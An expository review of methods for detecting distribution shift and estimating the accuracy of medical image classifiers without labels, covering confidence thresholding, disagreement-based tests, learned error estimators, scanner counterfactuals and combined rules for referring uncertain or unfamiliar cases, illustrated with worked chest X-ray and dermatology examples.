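An alarm is a reason to investigate, and what to check depends on which monitor raised it. Badea and colleagues suggest that if the features change but the outputs do not, the hospital should check scanner settings, image processing and whether the right scans are reaching the model. They say it should recalibrate or withdraw the model only if it has further evidence, such as a change in the outputs or a measured loss of performance. This advice fits their experiments, but they did not test it in a hospital.

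In their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies similarly suggest that a hospital could record what its images are like when it accepts a model, then measure performance again if the images change in a relevant way.

That measurement doesn't have to cover every scan. Rabanser and colleagues trained a network to distinguish new images from old ones, then checked the original classifier's predictions on the images that looked most typical of the new batch. Labelling between a thousandth and a hundredth of the batch gave them a good approximation of the classifier's accuracy. For a hospital with 10,000 new scans, that would mean asking radiologists to review between 10 and 100. But these scans differ most from the old ones, so if only a small part of the batch has shifted, their error rate may be much higher than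 the whole batch's.

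## Can a drop in performance be estimated without labels?

A shift alarm does not show whether a classifier has become less accurate, and the diagnoses needed to check this may arrive months later or never. Some methods therefore try to estimate performance from the new images and the classifier's outputs. Others raise an alarm only when performance seems to have dropped. All of them start from labelled images on which the classifier's performance has already been measured.

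### Counting the confident predictions

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple estimate called average thresholded confidence (ATC). For chest X-rays, it works like this:

1. Run the classifier on labelled X-rays that were not in its training set, and measure its accuracy. Suppose it reads 900 of 1,000 correctly.
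2. Find the confidence level that exactly 900 of the 1,000 predictions reach, whether or not those are the correct ones. Suppose this is 0.72.
3. Run the classifier on unlabelled X-rays from the new hospital, and count how many predictions reach 0.72. If 1,640 of 2,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

If *g*(*x*) is the confidence score and *t* the threshold, the two steps are:

Choose t so that: share of labelled images with g(x) ≥ t = accuracy on labelled images

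Estimated accuracy = share of new images with g(x) ≥ t

Two older methods use the average confidence instead. Suppose it is 95% on the labelled X-rays and 91% on the new ones. The simpler method uses the new average as the estimated accuracy, which gives 91%. The difference-of-confidences method subtracts the four-point fall in average confidence from the known accuracy of 90%, which gives 86%. The three methods give 91%, 86% and 82% for the same X-rays, and the hospital cannot tell from the images which is closest to the true accuracy.

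Garg and colleagues compared such estimates with true accuracy, mostly on photographs. The next table gives the estimates' average error in percentage points for one network design, with ATC using entropy as its score.

| Test images | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Living things, subtypes seen in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
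| Living things, unseen subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, subtypes seen in training | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, unseen subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC gave the most accurate estimates in every row of the table, but its estimates were much worse on unseen subtypes. Unseen subtypes in photographs are the equivalent of manifestation shift in medical images, the shift that most harmed the skin lesion classifier tested by Bungert and colleagues. An error of 18 points could make a true accuracy of 65% look like 83%.

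Roschewitz (2023) argues in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* that such failures occur partly because softmax probabilities are a poor indicator of whether an image is of an unfamiliar type.

### From accuracy to missed disease

If 5% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, a classifier that never reports one is 95% accurate, so high accuracy doesn't rule out the failures that matter most to a hospital. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends ATC to estimate the whole confusion matrix, which counts true and false positives and negatives.

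The method uses separate thresholds for positive and negative predictions. Suppose a classifier reports fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) in 300 of 1,000 new X-rays. If 70% of these positive reports reach their threshold, the estimate is 210 true positives and 90 false positives. If 90% of the 700 negative reports reach theirs, the estimate is 630 true negatives and 70 false negatives. The estimated recall, the share of diseased patients that the classifier finds, is 210 / 280, or 75%.

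The researchers used three public collections of chest X-rays. For each collection, they trained separate classifiers for pleural effusion, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, then estimated each classifier's performance on its own collection and on the other two. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

| Measure | Split ATC, own collection | Split ATC, other collections | Plain ATC, other collections | Average confidence, other collections |
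|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Specificity | 0.2 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| Recall | 4.0 | 10.5 | 16.0 | 12.4 |
| Share of positive reports that are right | 0.9 | 14.8 | 23.6 | 47.6 |
| Diagnostic AUROC | 0.5 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 7.9 |

Flühmann and colleagues conclude that their methods reliably predict clinically relevant measures. That is fair for accuracy and specificity but overstated for the other measures. If 60% of positive reports are right, an error of 15 points gives an estimate of 45% or 75%, and a hospital might respond differently to those two figures. Splitting the predictions also didn't always help. With the difference-of-confidences method, it raised the error for recall from 14.6 to 18.8 points.

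They also tested a misleading cue by adding white bars to the sides of some X-rays. In 80% of the training images, the bars were either present with effusion or absent without it. When they reduced this share in the test images, the classifier's performance fell. The estimates fell too, but not far enough. Garg and colleagues had proved that ATC tracks this kind of change correctly in a simplified problem with two features. On the X-rays, ATC and its split version still did better than the alternatives.

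### When a disease becomes rarer

The estimates were least accurate when Flühmann and colleagues changed the prevalence of effusion from 38% in the original X-rays to values between 5% and 95%. Plain ATC still worked well for measures that do not depend on prevalence, such as recall. Split ATC was better for measures that do, such as the share of positive reports that are correct, but its errors were large, and no method estimated both kinds of measure well.

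To see what goes wrong, suppose a classifier reports effusion in 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who do not. In 1,000 X-rays, 380 with effusion, it makes 304 correct positive reports and 62 false ones, so 83% of its positive reports are right. Split ATC sets its confidence threshold so that 304 of the 366 positive reports reach it. Suppose 274 of those 304 are correct and 30 are false.

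At another hospital, only 50 of 1,000 patients have effusion. The classifier makes 40 correct positive reports and 95 false ones, so 30% of its positive reports are correct. If the same shares of correct and false reports reach the confidence threshold as before, 36 of the correct reports and 46 of the false ones will reach it. The estimated share of correct reports is then 82 / 135, or 61%, about twice the true figure.

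A hospital that knew that only the prevalence had changed could do better. If π is the new prevalence, the share of X-rays with a positive report must be:

0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.135

The solution is 5%, from which the hospital can calculate the correct figure of 30%. But this works only if the assumption is true.

### Identical images, different diagnoses

Suppose there are only two kinds of X-ray, those with a shadow at the base of the lung and those without. The classifier reports effusion whenever it finds a shadow. A new batch contains 135 X-rays with a shadow and 865 without.

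One explanation is that effusion has become rarer, in which case 40 of the 135 patients have it. Another is that doctors now send different patients for X-rays but a shadow still means effusion 83% of the time, in which case 112 have it. The images, outputs and confidence scores are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both and be wrong in at least one.

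Garg and colleagues proved that no method can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled images without further assumptions, even given complete knowledge of the old images, their labels, and the new images. The assumptions have to determine *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each diagnosis given the image, for the new images. Common assumptions are that this probability has not changed (covariate shift) or that only the prevalence has changed (label shift).

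No estimate based on the images alone can detect a change in diagnostic criteria. If radiologists agree to count smaller amounts of fluid as effusion, the correct label of some X-rays changes even though the X-rays stay the same.

Newer methods also depend on an assumption about the type of shift. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimator for tabular data that assumes covariate shift. That assumption may be reasonable when a hospital has replaced a scanner and changed nothing else, but the hospital has to know from its own records that nothing else changed.

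### Training classifiers to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, do not estimate accuracy. They test whether the training data still settle how the classifier should read the new images:

1. Take a small batch of new images, such as 20, and record the deployed classifier's predictions.
2. Train a second classifier to be correct on the original training images but to contradict the deployed one on as many of the 20 as possible. The new images get so little weight that all 20 together count for less than one training image.
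3. Train further classifiers, up to five in all, on the images that none has yet contradicted.
4. Repeat the procedure with many batches of 20 familiar images. Raise an alarm if the share of contradicted images in the new batch is higher than in 95% of the familiar batches.

Suppose that in 95 of 100 familiar batches, the extra classifiers contradict the deployed one on at most six images. If they contradict it on 11 images in a new batch, the hospital gets an alarm. A classifier can hardly change its answer for an image that closely resembles many training images without making mistakes on those training images. If it can change its answer easily, the training data did not determine that answer.

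The test needs very few images. On lymph-node tissue from unfamiliar hospitals, it detected the shift in 97% of ten-image batches, compared with 42% for the best of seven rival methods. With 50 images, it detected the shift in every batch, compared with 89% for the best rival. On heart disease records from several health systems, it detected 45% of shifts with ten patients, 88% with 20 and all with 50.

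These results show that the test is sensitive, but not that it can distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. Accuracy dropped in all three shifts in the main comparison, and false alarms were measured only on batches with no shift. A prediction that the test contradicts may also be correct, since the test shows only that another answer is consistent with the training data.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) did include benign shifts when they adapted the idea to large pretrained models for tabular data. Across 14 datasets, their monitor matched or beat 15 alternatives at detecting harmful shifts and had the best balance between detecting them and ignoring benign shifts. The theoretical support is weaker, because their proof that harmful shifts produce a distinct signal covers only very severe shifts, and its main condition held on none of the ten datasets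 where they checked it.

### Predicting which images have large errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. Such predictions are usually poor, and in their experiments on tabular data the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in error. They therefore use it only to flag inputs that probably have a large error, and choose the cut-offs on labelled data.

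Suppose that 150 of 1,000 labelled images have a large error. The second model flags 100 images, 85 of which have a large error. After deployment, the share of flagged images rises from 10% to 22%. The hospital subtracts 1.5%, the share of labelled images that were falsely flagged, and concludes that at least 20.5% of the new images are flagged and have a large error, compared with 8.5% before. The hospital gets an alarm if the increase exceeds a chosen tolerance by more than random variation could explain.

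The allowance for random variation holds for all checks together, so the hospital can check after each scan and still keep the chance of ever getting a false alarm below, say, 5%. An ordinary two-sample test repeated daily cannot do this. But the guarantee requires that the share of falsely flagged images does not rise above its original 1.5%. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this always holds exactly, though they found only small violations in their experiments. The guarantee also does not limit missed drops in performance.

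On simulated shifts in four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On census data from other American states and later years, the full method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but fewer than 2% of its alarms were false.

Badea and colleagues tried part of this approach on chest X-rays. Their second models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error, and the researchers warn that models this weak don't test the method fairly. They later added two more accurate classifiers. For these, predicting a rise in the Brier score from the change in the share of flagged images gave 0.76 times the baseline's error. Predicting it from the simple shift in average probabilities gave a lower error, 0.40 times the baseline's.

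### Redrawing old X-rays for a new scanner

A hospital that knows which scanner it will switch to can test the classifier before the change. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to redraw an X-ray as if it came from another scanner while largely preserving the patient's anatomy (*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*). The redrawn image keeps the original diagnosis, so nobody has to label it again, but the generator needs images from both scanners.

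They trained nine pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from each of two scanner types and tested them on the other type. Performance fell in one direction and rose in the other, and predictions from the redrawn images got the direction right every time. The correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for sharpening, the best simple alteration. On mammograms, the predicted direction was right in 96% of cases, but the method underestimated the drops, especially for one scanner.

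The figure of 0.93 is high partly because it combines a scanner change that hurt performance with one that helped. Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of the classifiers in pairs, was 0.49. A method that correctly predicted whether each change would help or hurt, but ranked the classifiers at random within each change, would also score about 0.5. The scanner experiment is therefore good evidence that redrawn images can show whether a change will do harm, but not that they can show which of several classifiers it will harm least.

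### What some true diagnoses add

The alarm proposed by Amoukou and colleagues adapts one that uses true labels, which Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) describe in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. The original method compares an upper bound on the classifier's original error rate with a lower bound on its average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The method assumes nothing about the type of shift, and it can register a change in diagnostic criteria because the labels reflect it.

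The drawback is that the alarm can be slow. Suppose a classifier misread 8% of 1,000 labelled X-rays before deployment. A standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality) gives the margin for an upper bound that has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low:

√(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.043

The upper bound is then 12.3%, and adding a tolerance of two percentage points sets the alarm level at 14.3%. If the classifier works normally for a year and its error rate then jumps to 20%, the average since deployment takes about 13 more months to pass 14.3%, even if the hospital checks every scan. More labelled X-rays at the start, or a tighter formula, would shorten the delay.

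Checking every scan is rarely possible. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones from another model:

Estimated error = error against synthetic labels on unlabelled images + (error against true labels − error against synthetic labels) on labelled images

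Suppose the classifier disagrees with the synthetic labels on 6% of 1,000 unlabelled X-rays. On 50 labelled X-rays, it disagrees with the radiologists on 12% and with the synthetic labels on 8%. The estimated error rate is 6% + (12% − 8%), or 10%. The difference in brackets corrects the average bias of the synthetic labels, so the limit on false alarms holds however bad those labels are. Good synthetic labels make the estimate more precise, which allows an earlier alarm.

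Labelling only the most atypical scans, as Rabanser and colleagues did, is better for finding a fault than for measuring overall performance. Suppose 100 of 2,000 scans come from a faulty scanner, and the classifier misreads half of those and 8% of the rest. A random sample of 50 scans would contain about five errors, compared with four if there were no fault, so the hospital would probably not notice the problem. If the 50 most atypical scans all came from the faulty scanner, about 25 would be misread and the hospital would find the problem, but the sample's 50% error rate would be far higher than the whole batch's rate of about 10%.

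### Medical changes that break each method

| Method | What has to remain true | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence thresholding | Confidence goes with accuracy as it did on the labelled images | A disease becomes rarer, so more positive reports are false |
| Trained disagreement | Each image keeps its old probability of disease | Radiologists adopt a new definition of the disease |
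| Learned error estimator | False flags do not become more common | A new scanner produces grainy images that the classifier reads correctly but the second model flags |
| Redrawn images | The new scanner changes only how images look | The hospital uses the new scanner mainly for its sickest patients |
| Tracking with some true labels | The labelled cases are a random sample of incoming cases | Only patients with worrying X-rays get a CT scan that confirms the diagnosis |

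Confident errors can cause all of the first three methods to miss a drop in performance. Bungert and colleagues studied some malignant skin lesions that the classifier mistook for ordinary benign ones. If such lesions became common, many wrong predictions would have high confidence, and ATC would count them as correct. Newly trained classifiers could not easily disagree with these predictions without also misclassifying the benign lesions in the training set. An error estimator would probably miss the errors too, because similar lesions in its labelled data were nearly all classified correctly. A random sample of biopsy results would reveal the drop.

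### Why a batch estimate cannot pick out patients

ATC can estimate the number of errors correctly without showing which readings are wrong. In the first example, 100 of 1,000 labelled X-rays fell below the threshold and the classifier misread 100, but these need not be the same X-rays. Suppose only 45 of the low-confidence readings are wrong. The other 55 errors are then above the threshold, and 55 correct readings are below it. The estimated accuracy is still exactly right, but a radiologist who reread only the 100 low-confidence X-rays would miss 55 of the 100 errors.

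The estimate would match on these X-rays even if the confidence scores were random, because the method chooses the threshold to make it match. Good agreement on familiar images is therefore not evidence that the same scores can be used to detect failures.

The two kinds of warning also call for different responses. As Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) explain in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, drift detection is meant to lead to action on the model, such as retraining or withdrawing it. When a safeguard flags a single unusual image, the usual assumption is that the model still works but may be wrong about that image.

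A batch estimate can also hide a group of patients for whom the classifier works badly. An overall accuracy of 82% might combine 86% for most patients with 50% for the one in ten who had a portable X-ray in intensive care. The hospital could estimate accuracy separately for each group, but estimates for small groups are imprecise. With 40 X-rays, random variation alone could move an estimate of 82% by about 12 points in either direction.

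## When is flagging unfamiliar images the right goal?

The clearest argument for shift detection comes from patients whose disease is not among a classifier's possible answers. Any prediction for them is wrong, so flagging their images as unfamiliar also flags errors. Three other arguments concern the use of models outside the conditions they were tested in, the choice of a remedy when images change, and the cost of labels.

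### Diseases the model cannot name

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of skin conditions from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. The 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of cases. The rest were spread over 199 rare conditions. Some of these had only one case, which is too few to train a classifier to recognise them.

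A classifier that can name only the 26 common conditions is wrong about every patient with a rare condition, but a classifier that only separates benign from malignant lesions could still be right about some of these patients.

The researchers tested several scores on 1,192 cases of common conditions and 937 cases of 65 rare conditions excluded from training. The outlier AUROC measures how well each score separated the two groups.

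| Score | Outlier AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.68 | 69% |
| Softmax baseline | 0.72 | 69% |
| One extra class for all rare conditions | 0.76 | 73% |
| A separate extra class for each rare condition in training | 0.79 | 74% |
| Five varied networks with separate extra classes | 0.83 | 76% |

The last three methods learned from 1,111 cases of 68 other rare conditions. When each rare condition has its own class, the network adds up the 68 probabilities to estimate the chance that a patient has none of the common conditions. The AUROC rose from 0.73 with 17 rare conditions in training to 0.79 with all 68, so more examples might improve it further.

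At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, even the best system misclassified 61% of the other. It did better on conditions that can cause permanent impairment or death if untreated, with an AUROC of 0.89, but the test included only 64 such cases.

A supporter of failure detection can accept this argument, because every case of an unseen disease is already labelled as an error. The argument is a reason to include unseen diseases in tests of failure detectors, but not a reason to ignore other errors. In 1,000 patients with the original mix of conditions, 200 would have a rare condition, and the best system would misdiagnose about 190 of the other 800, so a perfect detector of unseen diseases would catch only about half of the errors.

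The two goals also coincide when an image has nothing to do with the model's task. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that photographs of the outside of the eye, and even chest X-rays, can end up in software for retinal photographs. Such images may be fairly easy to recognise, and Jaeger and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance could beat softmax when the unfamiliar images looked nothing like the familiar ones. A simple filter for unrelated images is worth having even if it catches no other errors.

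### Right answers outside the tested conditions

Suppose a model validated only on adults reads a child's X-ray correctly. The failure label marks this reading as a success, but the validation study provides no evidence that the model will read the next child's X-ray correctly. Even 20 correct readings in a row would be weak evidence, since a model with a 14% error rate would produce such a streak about 5% of the time.

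A correct answer can also depend on something irrelevant. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound scans without written annotations. They then tested the classifiers on 478 images that had these artefacts. They also made a second version of each image by covering the artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the image.

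The classifier got some diagnoses right only when the artefact was present. When the researchers used the softmax baseline to filter out doubtful predictions, these diagnoses made up a larger share of the accepted artefact images. One reason is that an artefact can raise the classifier's confidence if it resembles a pattern from training. These diagnoses count as successes in the failure AUROC, although they could become errors if rulers started to appear beside different kinds of lesion.

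The failure score may also stop working outside the conditions in which it was tested. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) evaluated a safeguard on two collections of retinal photographs. On photographs from the collection used for training, the safeguard referred 73 of 366 cases, and the accepted cases contained no missed disease. On the second collection, with about the same share of cases referred, the accepted cases included 519 patients with missed disease, compared with 72 when the model was trained on that collection.

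*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compared scores for rejecting tissue images under a distribution shift. As one score rejected more images, the classifier became less accurate on the remaining ones, while another score improved accuracy as intended.

*SpatialUQ* (2026) presents a failure score for chest X-rays. In testing, the score led to 4.3% of images being referred, and 59% of those referrals were correct. The paper advises against relying on the score under severe covariate shift, but a hospital can follow that advice only if it can recognise such a shift.

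These results are a good reason to record the conditions in which a model and its safeguard have passed a test, but a weaker reason to reject every image that looks unusual. Checking the patient's age and the scanner's model name catches many violations of those conditions more reliably than checking the model's internal features. A novelty detector also cannot help when a model gets a familiar image right for a bad reason.

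Rejection need not be permanent. Once the hospital has tested the model on enough children's X-rays with known diagnoses, it can use the error rate to decide whether to accept them. Until then, referring them all is a reasonable precaution, even if the model would have read most of them correctly.

### Finding the cause of a shift

Recalibration can correct for a change in prevalence. After a change of scanner, however, it may make the probabilities worse, and the hospital may need to adjust the images or retrain the model instead. The hospital cannot tell which remedy to use from an estimated drop in accuracy alone.

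In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues distinguish prevalence shift, covariate shift (which here includes new scanners and new patient groups), and a mixture of both. They combine two tests. The output test compares the model's predicted probabilities in the new batch with those in a reference set. The feature test applies the maximum mean discrepancy, the two-sample distance described earlier, to features from a separate network trained on images without labels.

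The method works like this:

1. Run both tests. If neither finds a significant difference, report no shift.
2. If there is a difference, estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the reference set to match that prevalence. For example, if pneumonia appears to have risen from 10% to 25%, draw a new reference set in which 25% of the X-rays show pneumonia.
4. Repeat the feature test. If the difference has gone, the change in prevalence explains it.
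5. If the features still differ, there is a covariate shift. Repeat the output test to see whether prevalence has changed as well. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift. Otherwise, report a covariate shift alone.

The output test and feature tests each miss shifts that the other detects. On chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women. On mammograms, it detected 25% of scanner changes in batches of 250 examinations, while feature tests with trained networks detected at least 80%. The output test was clearly better at detecting changes in prevalence, of which feature tests detected fewer than half.

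The method was tested on shifts created by resampling chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. It correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. For changes of scanner or site, it was right 89% of the time with 500 images (250 examinations for mammography). For mixed shifts, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

The method cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, because it reports both as covariate shift. A scanner that raises the predicted probabilities could also look like a rise in disease prevalence. The resampled reference set would then match the new outputs but not the new features. As a result, the method would report a mixed shift even though prevalence had not changed.

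The second step also assumes that X-rays with pneumonia look the same as before and only their number has changed. In the paper's formal definition of prevalence shift, however, the probability of disease given the image stays constant. This appears to be a slip, since that probability usually rises when a disease becomes more common.

This is a strong argument for dataset-shift detection, which failure detection cannot replace. But it applies only to batches of images, and the hospital still needs to measure performance to decide whether the change requires a remedy.

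### Are outlier labels really cheaper?

Because outlier labels for a change of scanner require no diagnoses, researchers can build a large test of shift detection cheaply.

Guérin and colleagues reply that researchers already have labelled test sets, so they only need to run the model and compare its predictions with the labels. This is true of public benchmarks, but it is less helpful to a hospital that has a new scanner and no confirmed diagnoses.

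A hospital needs true diagnoses to test a failure detector, but not to run one. Testing a shift detector on outlier labels saves money but does not show how many errors the detector would catch. If the hospital already knows that an image came from a new scanner, it can refer the image without a detector.

Outlier labels also save no work for unseen diseases, because someone has to diagnose a patient before anyone can say that the disease is not on the classifier's list. Roy and colleagues combined the opinions of several dermatologists to decide which condition each case showed. Outlier labels therefore take the least work for changes of scanner, where the classifier may well read an unfamiliar image correctly, and much more for unseen diseases, which it is certain to get wrong.

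### Chow's rule

A hospital can pursue both goals by assigning a numerical loss to each kind of mistake and referring a case when referral has a lower expected loss than accepting the prediction. For familiar images, this is Chow's rule, under which a case is referred when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from referral.

If all errors are equally harmful, the expected harm is the probability of an error times the harm of one error. If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as a referral, the hospital should refer every case with an error probability above 10%. Diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray with an 80% probability of pneumonia has a 20% probability of error, so a radiologist should read that X-ray.

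Errors often differ in severity. Suppose a hospital assigns a loss of 20 to a missed pneumonia, 2 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a referral. If the model is 95% sure that a patient does not have pneumonia, the expected loss from accepting its answer is 0.05 × 20, or 1.0. If it is only 80% sure that another patient has pneumonia, the expected loss is 0.20 × 2, or 0.4. The hospital should refer only the first patient, but the softmax baseline would rank the second higher for referral because the model is less confident about that patient.

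Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities. A softmax probability has the further limitation that it is calculated on the assumption that the true diagnosis is one of the model's classes.

### Adding unfamiliar images to the rule

Xia and Bouganis named the combined problem *selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data*, or SCOD. The aim is to refer both unfamiliar images and familiar ones that the classifier is likely to get wrong. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, write the total cost as:

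L(h, r) = (1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(y ≠ h(x), r(x) = 0) + c_in · P_in(r(x) = 1) + c_out · P_out(r(x) = 0)

The symbols mean:

- *x* is an image, *y* its true class and *h*(*x*) the classifier's prediction.
- *r*(*x*) is 1 if the system refers the image and 0 if it accepts the prediction.
- P_in is a probability among familiar images, and P_out is a probability among unfamiliar ones.
- c_in is the weight on referring a familiar image, and c_out is the weight on accepting an unfamiliar one. The remaining weight, 1 − c_in − c_out, applies to accepted errors on familiar images.

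The weights reflect both how serious each mistake is and how common unfamiliar images are. The system that minimises this cost predicts the most probable class and refers image *x* when:

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − max P_in(y | x)) + c_out · P_out(x) / P_in(x) > c_in

Here max P_in(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the most likely class, assuming that the image is familiar. The density ratio, P_out(*x*) / P_in(*x*), compares how common such images are among unfamiliar and familiar cases. If c_out is 0, the rule becomes Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, the rule becomes pure OOD detection, because errors on familiar images carry no weight and only the density ratio matters.

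The dermatology study supplies a set of costs. Roy and colleagues charged 1 for any wrong diagnosis, 0.5 for referring a patient with a common condition and nothing for referring one with an unseen condition. They checked these rough values with a dermatologist. If 20% of patients have an unseen condition, the weights are in the proportions 0.8 for errors on common conditions, 0.4 for unnecessary referrals and 0.2 for accepted unseen conditions. Scaled to add up to one, they are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Multiplying both sides of the rule by 7 gives:

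Refer if 4 × (1 − highest probability) + density ratio > 2

Here is the rule applied to three invented photographs:

| Photograph | Highest probability | Density ratio | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical eczema | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Accept |
| Familiar-looking rash with three plausible diagnoses | 0.40 | 0.2 | 2.6 | Refer |
| Strange lesion with a confident diagnosis | 0.97 | 5 | 5.1 | Refer |

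The second photograph is ambiguous but looks familiar, and its low predicted probability is enough to justify a referral. The third looks unfamiliar, although its predicted probability is high. Only 20% of patients have an unseen condition, but photographs like this one are five times as common among them as among patients with common conditions, so this patient has a 56% chance of having an unseen condition.

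### Why neither score is enough alone

No threshold on the softmax probability works for all three photographs. A threshold would have to be above 0.97 to refer the strange lesion, and it would then refer the typical eczema too. The density ratio alone also fails, because it is the same for the eczema and the ambiguous rash.

Softmax confidence can even rank cases in the wrong order. Suppose a classifier knows only conditions A and B. One patient has a 30% chance of A, a 10% chance of B and a 60% chance of a condition the classifier does not know. Softmax divides all the probability between A and B, so A gets 75%. A second patient has a 55% chance of A and a 45% chance of B. A safeguard that refers the least confident cases first would refer the second patient before the first, although a diagnosis of A has a 70% chance of being wrong for the first patient and only a 45% chance for the second.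 Narasimhan and colleagues prove that softmax can disagree with the best rule at every possible threshold.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reach a similar rule from a different formulation of the problem. They require the system to accept a minimum share of familiar images, then minimise a weighted sum of its error rate on the familiar images it accepts and the share of unfamiliar images it accepts. The best score is again the expected loss from an error plus a constant times the density ratio. On a graph with these two quantities as its axes, a straight line separates the images to accept from those to refer.

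The combined rule leaves the dispute over new scanners unresolved because its last term penalizes every accepted unfamiliar image, even when the model's prediction is correct. This makes no difference for an unseen disease, since every prediction is wrong. For a new scanner, a hospital that considers untested use unacceptable in itself should keep the penalty, while one that cares only about wrong predictions should replace it with the probability that the model's prediction is wrong.

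### Estimating the density ratio

The rule is optimal only if the hospital knows the density ratio, which depends on unfamiliar images it may never have seen. Franc and colleagues prove that no method can learn from familiar images alone a rule that is near-optimal for every kind of unfamiliar image. A method that uses only familiar images therefore relies on an assumption about what unfamiliar ones will look like.

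Xia and Bouganis proposed one such method, the Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). It multiplies the doubt in the softmax probability by a factor that grows as an image looks stranger:

SIRC score = −(1 − s₁) · (1 + exp(−b(s₂ − a)))

Here s₁ is the highest softmax probability, s₂ is a second score that should be lower for unfamiliar images, and *a* and *b* are constants that a developer sets using familiar images. A low combined score leads to a referral. If s₁ is exactly 1, the first factor is zero and the image gets the best possible combined score, however unfamiliar it is. This can happen in practice because computers often round high softmax probabilities to 1. Like the optimal rule, Narasimhan and colleagues' method adds the two kinds of doubt instead of multiplying them.

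Adding the two scores helps only if the second one works. Narasimhan and colleagues tested a classifier of everyday photographs on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, measuring performance by an average penalty (lower is better). When the unfamiliar images showed bowel tissue, the additive rule with one strangeness score had a penalty of 0.149, compared with 0.161 for SIRC using the same score and 0.218 for softmax alone. When they showed textures, the additive rule did worse than softmax alone, with a penalty of 0.252 compared with 0.220.

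Both research groups also describe methods that learn the density ratio from unlabelled images collected after deployment, which include both familiar and unfamiliar cases. A hospital could use its own incoming scans, but the unfamiliar images it sees later may differ from those it collected. In the experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues, the additive rules that used only familiar images often did better when the unfamiliar test images differed from those in the collected mixture.

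### Medical tests of combined rules

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* describes testing on errors and outliers together as more realistic but under-explored. There are few medical examples of such tests. In the more recent of two examples, Anthony and Kamnitsas first compared the softmax baseline with the Mahalanobis distance on images with rulers and annotations. The table gives AUROCs for one of their two network designs.

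| Score | Detecting rulers | Detecting errors, skin | Detecting annotations | Detecting errors, breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The Mahalanobis distance was much better at finding the artefacts, while softmax was better at finding errors, though only slightly for skin images. The researchers then used both with the other network design, first removing the images with the largest Mahalanobis distances and then the remaining predictions with low softmax confidence. The predictions they kept were more accurate, and artefacts influenced fewer of them.

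Using both filters increased referrals. If each filter accepted 75% of familiar images and the two worked independently, only 56% would pass both. The comparison did not hold the number of referrals constant, so part of the gain in accuracy may have come from referring more cases. A fairer test would compare the two filters against a stricter softmax threshold that refers as many cases. The familiar test sets were also small, with about 140 skin photographs and 55 ultrasound scans.

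Two separate filters also differ from the optimal rule because they accept an image that narrowly passes both, even if its doubtful diagnosis and its unfamiliarity together would justify a referral.

In the earlier study, Roy and colleagues used their cost table to compare the five varied networks with a simpler group of five that had one extra class for rare conditions. The varied group had the lower cost at every detection rate the researchers set for unseen conditions, and its cost was lowest when it caught 92% of them.

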